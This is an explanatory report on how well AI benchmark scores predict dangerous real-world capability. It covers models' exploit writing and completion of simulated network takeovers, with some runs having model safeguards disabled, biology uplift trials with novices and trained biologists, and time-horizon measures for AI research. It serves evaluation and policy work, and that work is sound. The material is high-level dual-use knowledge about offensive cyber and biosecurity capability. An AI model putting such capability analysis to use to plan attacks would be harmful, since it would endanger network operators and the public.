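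Anthropic's models improved abruptly at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of software. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser and asked it to write exploits for them. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence from about 15 hacking benchmarks and also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits.

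If Anthropic's account is right, a dangerous skill can improve enormously without anyone training for it, so an official cannot be reassured because a developer's training plans leave out hacking. But Anthropic trains heavily for programming, which is closely related to hacking, and this weakens the evidence for the deep world. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that help the model fix flaws also help it exploit them. Thorndike would expect transfer between two such similar skills. In a deep world, skills that have little to do with code would also show comparable gains.

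Anthropic said it did not "explicitly" train for hacking, but the general training data may still have included security material. To measure the effect of that material, the company would have to train a second copy of the model without it and compare the two, which would be extremely expensive at this scale. The abrupt improvement also doesn't imply that general ability jumped. If one missing skill is the bottleneck in writing an exploit, a modest improvement in that skill could take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often.

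Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, suggests that scores rise together because developers train for everything, rather than because of one general ability. Anthropic said, according to ITPro, that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking capabilities during training. The blogger thezvi describes the model in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* as more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about equal at hacking. If scores depended only on one general ability, a developer could not improve a model overall while holding back one demanding skill.

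Opus 4.7 was a much smaller step than Mythos Preview, so its hacking ability might have improved very little even without these efforts. It is also unclear whether such training removes a skill or only makes the model less likely to use it. If the skill remains, someone able to retrain the model might recover it, and the general score would then be a better guide to the danger than the hacking score.

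## Whether separate hacking skills add up to a complete attack

A high hacking score usually means that a model solves separate problems well. To take over a company's network, a model has to solve dozens of them in a workable order. Hacking is a good area for studying whether narrow skills combine into a broader capability because evaluators have tested models on both separate problems and complete attacks, often using the same models for both.

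Capture-the-flag tasks began as competition puzzles for human hackers. A program can mark them by checking whether the solver retrieved the right hidden text. Most puzzles test one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network of several computers, the model gets an objective, such as taking control of the network, and has to work out the steps itself.

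The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it started building its own ranges because the public puzzles it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic, and lacked the monitoring that real defenders use. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around a company network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment.

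Puzzles are still useful for tracking progress because AISI has dozens of them and has timed human experts on more than a third. In May 2026 it had only two ranges, which is too few to fit a trend.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, explains in *CyScenarioBench* why it tests whole operations as well as individual tasks. Models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order, choose between routes or repair their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but these failures would make such tests overestimate it.

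### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of them necessary, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. The chance of completing the attack is then the product of the chances at each step. If the model has the same chance p at every step, the product is p³².

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 73% | about 1 in 24,000 |
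| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Between the second row and the last, the score on a test of separate steps would rise by nine percentage points, while the chance of a complete attack would rise from 3% to 72%. A complete attack can therefore become possible suddenly even if each skill improves gradually.

The first row uses Claude Mythos Preview's score on AISI's expert-level puzzles. In April 2026, it became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. If each step were equivalent to one more expert puzzle, the model would have had practically no chance of finishing. Many of the steps must therefore be easier than an expert puzzle, or the model must get more than one try at them, and probably both are true.

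Models with the same average score can also perform very differently in a chain of steps. A model could score 73% by solving every puzzle 73% of the time, or by always solving 73% of the puzzles and never solving the rest. The first model can get past any step by trying again, but a single step of a kind it never solves stops the second. An official therefore needs the results for each puzzle over repeated attempts, as well as the average.

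### Testing the simple model on The Last Ones

Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

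If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a 96.3% chance of success at each step, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. A 60% chance of finishing would mean 98.4% at each step. Doubling the completion rate would therefore have taken an improvement of about two percentage points per step, which few puzzle tests could detect.

Ten attempts per version is a small sample, however. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of their 20 attempts in total, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three completions more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

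The simple model also predicts how far an average attempt should get. An attempt completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ, so the expected number of steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

With p at 96.3%, the simple model predicts an average of about 18 steps per attempt, but AISI observed 22. The three complete attempts account for 96 steps, so the seven that failed averaged roughly 18, compared with the simple model's prediction of about 12. Mythos Preview seems to have passed the early steps more easily than the later ones.

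Opus 4.6 also finished less often than the simple model predicts. Its average of 16 steps implies a 95.3% chance of passing each step, and so a 22% chance of finishing. It should have finished about two of its ten attempts, but it finished none. Luck could explain the result for either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, since the number of steps completed varies widely between attempts. But the results are easier to fit if some steps are harder than others. For example, if Mythos Preview was certain to pass the first ten steps and had a 94.7% chance at each of the other 22, it would finish 30% of the time and complete about 22 steps on average.

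In the most uneven case, the model always completes 31 of the steps and sometimes fails the remaining one. The rise from three completions to six would then mean that its chance of completing that step had doubled, and an evaluator who happened to test that skill would have seen a large jump. An official therefore can't tell from the completion rates alone whether a model has become slightly better at everything or much better at one thing.

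A bottleneck can make a test's name misleading, as it did with Cooling Tower. The first version of Mythos Preview failed the test because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, not on the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Retries and token budgets

A model that fails a step can often try something else. Suppose each try succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the model notices when it has failed.

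| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of passing the step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 77% |

A model with mediocre skills can therefore complete a long attack if it recovers well from failure, even when a more skilled model fails because it keeps repeating the same mistake. In practice, retries help less than this because they are not fully independent. A model that has misunderstood the network will probably misunderstand it on the next try too.

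Retries use tokens, which is one reason the budget affects the result so much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Most earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failed step, so testers used to assume that a larger budget made little difference.

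AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase could put the model past a safety threshold. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, which a criminal could afford.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest model, which had stalled at a low level, and the newer version of Mythos Preview, which already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability or that it has little of the task left to do.

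McFadyen and colleagues also separated two kinds of progress on the puzzles. Newer models could solve more of them, and they failed less often on the ones they could solve. Both gains were greatest on the harder puzzles. In a long attack, the first gain means that fewer steps are impossible for the model however often it retries, and the second means that it needs fewer retries on the steps it can complete.

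### Whether the puzzle scores foretold the jump

Puzzle scores rose before Mythos Preview completed a range, so they gave some warning, but they were a poor predictor of when it would happen.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes at that success rate. The Last Ones range takes an expert 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or a little over six doublings. If progress had continued from Sonnet 4.5 at the faster rate, models would have reached tasks of that length in early 2028, almost two years after Mythos Preview first finished the range.

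Some of that error comes from comparing results that were measured differently. The trend is based on an 80% success rate, not 30%, and AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per puzzle so that it could compare models over the years. But the trend was also wrong about the puzzles themselves, on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than it predicted.

By then, the puzzles were too easy to measure the best models. Six of them take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit. An official could not have used those six tasks to tell which model was more likely to complete an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports the same problem with Cybench, the public set of puzzles, because Mythos has solved all of them.

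*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a failed test result can become outdated. In an earlier study at the research organisation RAND, people had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, and almost none solved the harder puzzles. By April 2026, Claude Code, an agent that runs programs itself, solved every puzzle in under an hour using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, at a total cost of less than $20. The models were newer and no longer had to work through a person, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Yet Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so its success on RAND's puzzles was not proof that it could complete an attack.

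In its June 2026 review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined the hacking benchmarks into an index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI gave two reasons why some people had judged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to be about equal. Several early comparisons used the first version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score, and the gap appeared only on newer, harder ones. However, the index is not independent evidence that puzzle results predicted the jump, because it includes AISI's ranges, and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from them and from hard tests of writing exploits.

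The review expresses less confidence that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but the companies with access to Mythos Preview had up to $100 million of credit to spend looking for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In the code of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

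Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the faulty code may not run on the target, or may run where the attacker can't reach it. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, writing exploits may have been the bottleneck, and counting the flaws they found would have been a poor way to predict whether they could complete an attack.

The clearest comparison of separate skills with complete attacks comes from tests of two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested both on single tasks, complete multi-stage scenarios, and challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

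| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Complete scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real products (226) | 15% | 38% |

On single tasks testing the first two skills, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored very well, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly. Success on complete scenarios more than doubled. The small gains on single tasks could explain the whole increase if a scenario requires several such tasks, because their success rates multiply. For example, if a scenario needed two tasks of the first kind and four of the second, Sol's chance of finishing would be 0.94² × 0.85⁴, or 46%, of Astra's, and 46% of Astra's 59% is 27%. Other combinations fit just as well, and so would an improvement in planning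 that the single tasks didn't measure.

GPT-6 Astra hardly improved at avoiding detection, so that skill can't explain its gain on the scenarios. The skill also can't have been strictly required in every scenario at the difficulty Irregular tested, because the model would then probably not have done better on the scenarios than on that skill. Anyone who had counted it as necessary would have predicted too little progress.

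An attack's chances are also hard to estimate step by step, as results from the challenges on real products suggest. Irregular sorted these challenges in advance by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so its success rate didn't fall as expected difficulty rose. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the highest category, so the labels did identify the hardest challenges. But if specialists can't reliably predict which tasks will be hard for a model, an official's estimates for the steps of an attack will be rough, and multiplying 32 of them will make the errors much larger.

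### Networks that fight back

AISI's first two ranges had no defensive tools and no one monitoring them. A model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so it could keep trying after a failed attempt.

Each failed try can alert defenders. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of its tries at each step and can retry without limit. With no defenders, it always finishes. If each failure carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out, the chance of passing a step before that happens is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 96%, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps falls to 26%. If defenders notice 30% of failures, it falls to 2%. The same model can therefore be very dangerous to a poorly monitored network but nearly harmless to a closely monitored one.

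AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed much less on single tasks: their scores on Irregular's first two kinds were six and 15 points apart.

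The people who knew most about the test and the models' earlier scores did not expect the jump. The range had taken five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several limits of the Zero Energy result. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had switched off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

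GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The cost would deter few attackers, but the time might matter more, since a security team on duty would have most of a day to notice the attack. AISI still said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

AISI and Irregular tested different targets, so this result does not necessarily contradict Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular used current products as they are sold, while AISI used a simulated company network with one protection missing and software updates from before September 2026. The word "hardened" covers a wide range of difficulty, so officials should be wary of it in any summary of these results.

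Irregular's scenarios are somewhat closer to a defended network because they include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may become suspicious. GPT-6 Astra's 59% on them is therefore better evidence about defended targets than a completed run of The Last Ones. It still doesn't show how the model would do against a skilled security team, and a model that avoids detection in only about half of the single tasks might do much worse against one. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with live defenders but note that these cost far more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

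Some evidence from real systems has come by accident. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. The incidents show that the models can reach some real organisations, but they are weak evidence about well-defended ones.

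## Whether a model's biology knowledge makes its users more capable

In the hacking tests, the model carried out the attack itself. In biology, a model mostly gives advice and a person does the laboratory work. An official who knows only that a model answers biology questions well therefore also has to infer what someone can do with the answers. The user has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong, and apply a correct answer in the laboratory.

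Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. A very knowledgeable model may provide little uplift if its users could have found the same facts with a search engine or can't use them.

Facts from a model may not be enough to make its users more capable, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) defines this as skills and intuitions that are hard to write down or teach because they come from experience or muscle memory. Some of it is judgement that an expert could put into words but rarely does, such as a hunch about why an experiment failed. A model might be able to supply that judgement, but physical skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them, takes practice.

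Concern about uplift grew in early 2025 because of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Until then, a trial organiser writes in an essay for METR, companies could cite models' below-expert scores to help rule out risks. After o3's result they no longer could, but the result didn't show that a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's work.

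### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

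Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

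| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning: assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues chose the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Four people completed all three core tasks with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of uplift on that measure.

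Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit from AI. The success rate was 68.8% for AI users and 55.3% for the other group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that chance would produce 2.5% of the time. AI users also finished this task about six days sooner. These results suggest that AI helped, but the study compared the groups on several tasks, and one of them was fairly likely to favour AI by chance.

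After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it, but the estimated probability that it helps at all is about 86%.

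People with AI also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also completed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step. An analysis of how far each person got avoids this problem. It put the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

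### What nine completions can show

The AI group's lower completion rate means very little, because it would have been higher than the other group's if two more people in the AI group had finished.

The low numbers are more informative about large effects. With four successes among 77 people, the true completion rate for beginners like these could plausibly be as high as 13%. If the true rate were 27%, a trial of this size would produce four or fewer successes only about one time in a million. An official can be confident that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of such beginners to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

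The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% finished without it. They calculate that, at this lower rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%. A trial would need roughly 900 people to have a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

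The table also shows that multiplying the average success rates on separate tasks would have underestimated how many people could finish the whole procedure. Nobody could start producing the virus before succeeding at cell culture, so the people who completed the core sequence were those who succeeded at both of the other core tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have finished. The actual rate was about twice as high in the AI group and three times as high in the internet group, because the same people tended to succeed at both. Some participants were presumably more able or more persistent, and the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions mostly failed at every task.

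Completing the core tasks is far from making a biological weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. The trial received industry funding from the Frontier Model Forum, but Hong and colleagues report that the Forum had no authority over the design.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too small to add much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would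 still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and o1 is older than most of the models in the Active Site trial.

### What forecasters had expected

While the Active Site trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

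| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual completion rates. But their two median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Their main mistake was to expect beginners to find the work much easier than it was.

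Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimate unchanged and nine raised it. They expected 7% of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

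### The same generation of models on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when the work stayed on a computer. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the people with AI also did better than experts who had the internet but no AI.

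The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. That gain can sound impressive as a ratio, but the novices still got most answers wrong. Ten of the participants did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, so those results depend heavily on a few people.

Even so, AI helped people far more on Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks than in Active Site's laboratory study. A difference in the models' abilities is unlikely to explain this, because both studies used models from around the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A low starting rate is easier to multiply, but that doesn't explain the gap either, because people without AI did about equally badly on Zhang and colleagues' problems and on Active Site's core sequence. An official who had generalised from the computer tasks to the laboratory would have expected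 far more uplift than Active Site found.

### Why the benchmarks promised more than the laboratory delivered

Experts write the benchmark questions, and a well-written question contains part of the solution because it describes the problem in the right terms and leaves out what doesn't matter. A beginner whose experiment failed may know only that nothing grew. Hong and colleagues think this explains some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their novices could pass an expert's question to the model.

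Newer benchmarks suggest that choosing what matters is hard for models too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of real experiments up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Unlike an expert, a beginner can't supply such a hint. However, the test has only 20 tasks, and its criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory did, which may not have been the only sensible choice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another benchmark, which uses raw laboratory evidence because the charts and images chosen for scientific papers may be less ambiguous.

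The models also gave bad advice. In the DNA task, participants had to decide which pieces to combine, and how, before doing any laboratory work. A computer can solve this problem. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, and reached a different conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Many of the 56 people had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the laboratory work may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

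Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that they handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces were probably also better at the laboratory work. But it shows how much one weakness in the models' advice could have lowered the result, and why a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about models released a year later.

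Many participants used the models poorly or very little. Although the models could comment on photographs of cells and equipment, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices must have failed to ask for good answers or to recognise them. However, people in the Active Site trial who used AI more were not clearly better at cell culture. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit.

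Hands-on skill is the most familiar explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text does. Yet people did best on the tasks that depended most on technique. About four in five passed the warm-up, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

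Jia and colleagues argue that officials should not treat all tacit knowledge as one barrier. They estimate that people learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but take years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They cite the thousands of students who compete each year to engineer organisms, but those students have teachers. The trial provides stronger evidence, because beginners in it learned cell culture without a teacher. Its poor result probably had more to do with a lack of judgement about what to try and what went wrong than with a lack of muscle memory.

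Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because working scientists report a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Whether trained users matter more

Beginners may be the wrong people to study. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory was behind the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, AI will make some trained people dangerous before it makes beginners dangerous, and an official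 who waits for a trial to show that AI helps beginners will learn of the danger late.

The main argument for studying beginners is that they far outnumber experts. If one group is a thousand times as large as another, raising its success rate by a tenth of a percentage point creates as many capable people as raising the smaller group's rate from zero to 100%. Experts also have less to gain where they can already do the work. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would want to cause harm and how close they already are to being capable of it, and uplift trials don't measure either.

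Developers have run some trials with trained biologists and published the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In a trial Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each one for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

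The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors. Ten people who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten in an earlier trial with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But no one produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical errors. The differences between models are uncertain because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

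The same model did much better on automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counted anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.574, compared with an expert average of 0.221. For the biologists' trial, Anthropic had set the corresponding mark at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors, but the Mythos group averaged far more. The model's high scores on narrower tests did not mean that even trained users could produce a workable plan with it.

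Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors when it wrote the procedure without a person, about as many as the biologists made with its help, so the users were probably not the main problem this time. More than a dozen specialists who examined the model separately found that it was overconfident, tended to suggest needlessly complicated approaches and often failed to challenge a user's mistaken assumptions. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

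Several of these specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least, the opposite of what the review suggests about trained users. One warned that they might think this because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field. Neither the ratings nor the written procedures test whether anyone could do the laboratory work. Anthropic says a large gap would remain even if someone wrote a perfect procedure, because the work is difficult for experts too.

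By June 2026, Anthropic was more worried, judging that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

### The cost and speed of trials

Cost is not the main reason large trials are rare. The METR essay puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another widely used set of biology questions.

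Time is a bigger obstacle. The trial took four people more than a year of work, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. A developer usually has between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. Testers can run an existing benchmark in that time, but benchmarks were most useful for showing that models were worse than experts, and models have since overtaken the experts.

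Trials with specialists are also hard to expand. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic that this later model probably can't replace the experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. But it notes that this judgement depends mostly on slow, subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

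The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the releases in between. The trials would show how much uplift to expect from a model with a given benchmark score. Once the organisers have recruited participants, giving them another model adds little to the cost, although comparing the models with one another would require many more people. The proposal relies on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model's weights.

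## Whether success on short software tasks predicts the ability to do AI research

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so a model could in principle do all of it, whereas in biology someone still has to carry out a model's advice in a laboratory. Developers watch for this capability because it could speed up AI progress. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. A developer would then have much less time to discover that a new model can attack networks or help make a virus, and to build safeguards before releasing it.

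OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Most tests of automated research focus on the building phase. A program can quickly check whether code works, but experts may need months to judge whether a research idea was worth pursuing. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model, so it has relied mainly on tasks that a computer can score.

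### How METR turns success rates into hours

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly uses expert estimates.

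The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the curve for a model with a two-hour time horizon and an assumed slope of 0.6.

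| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
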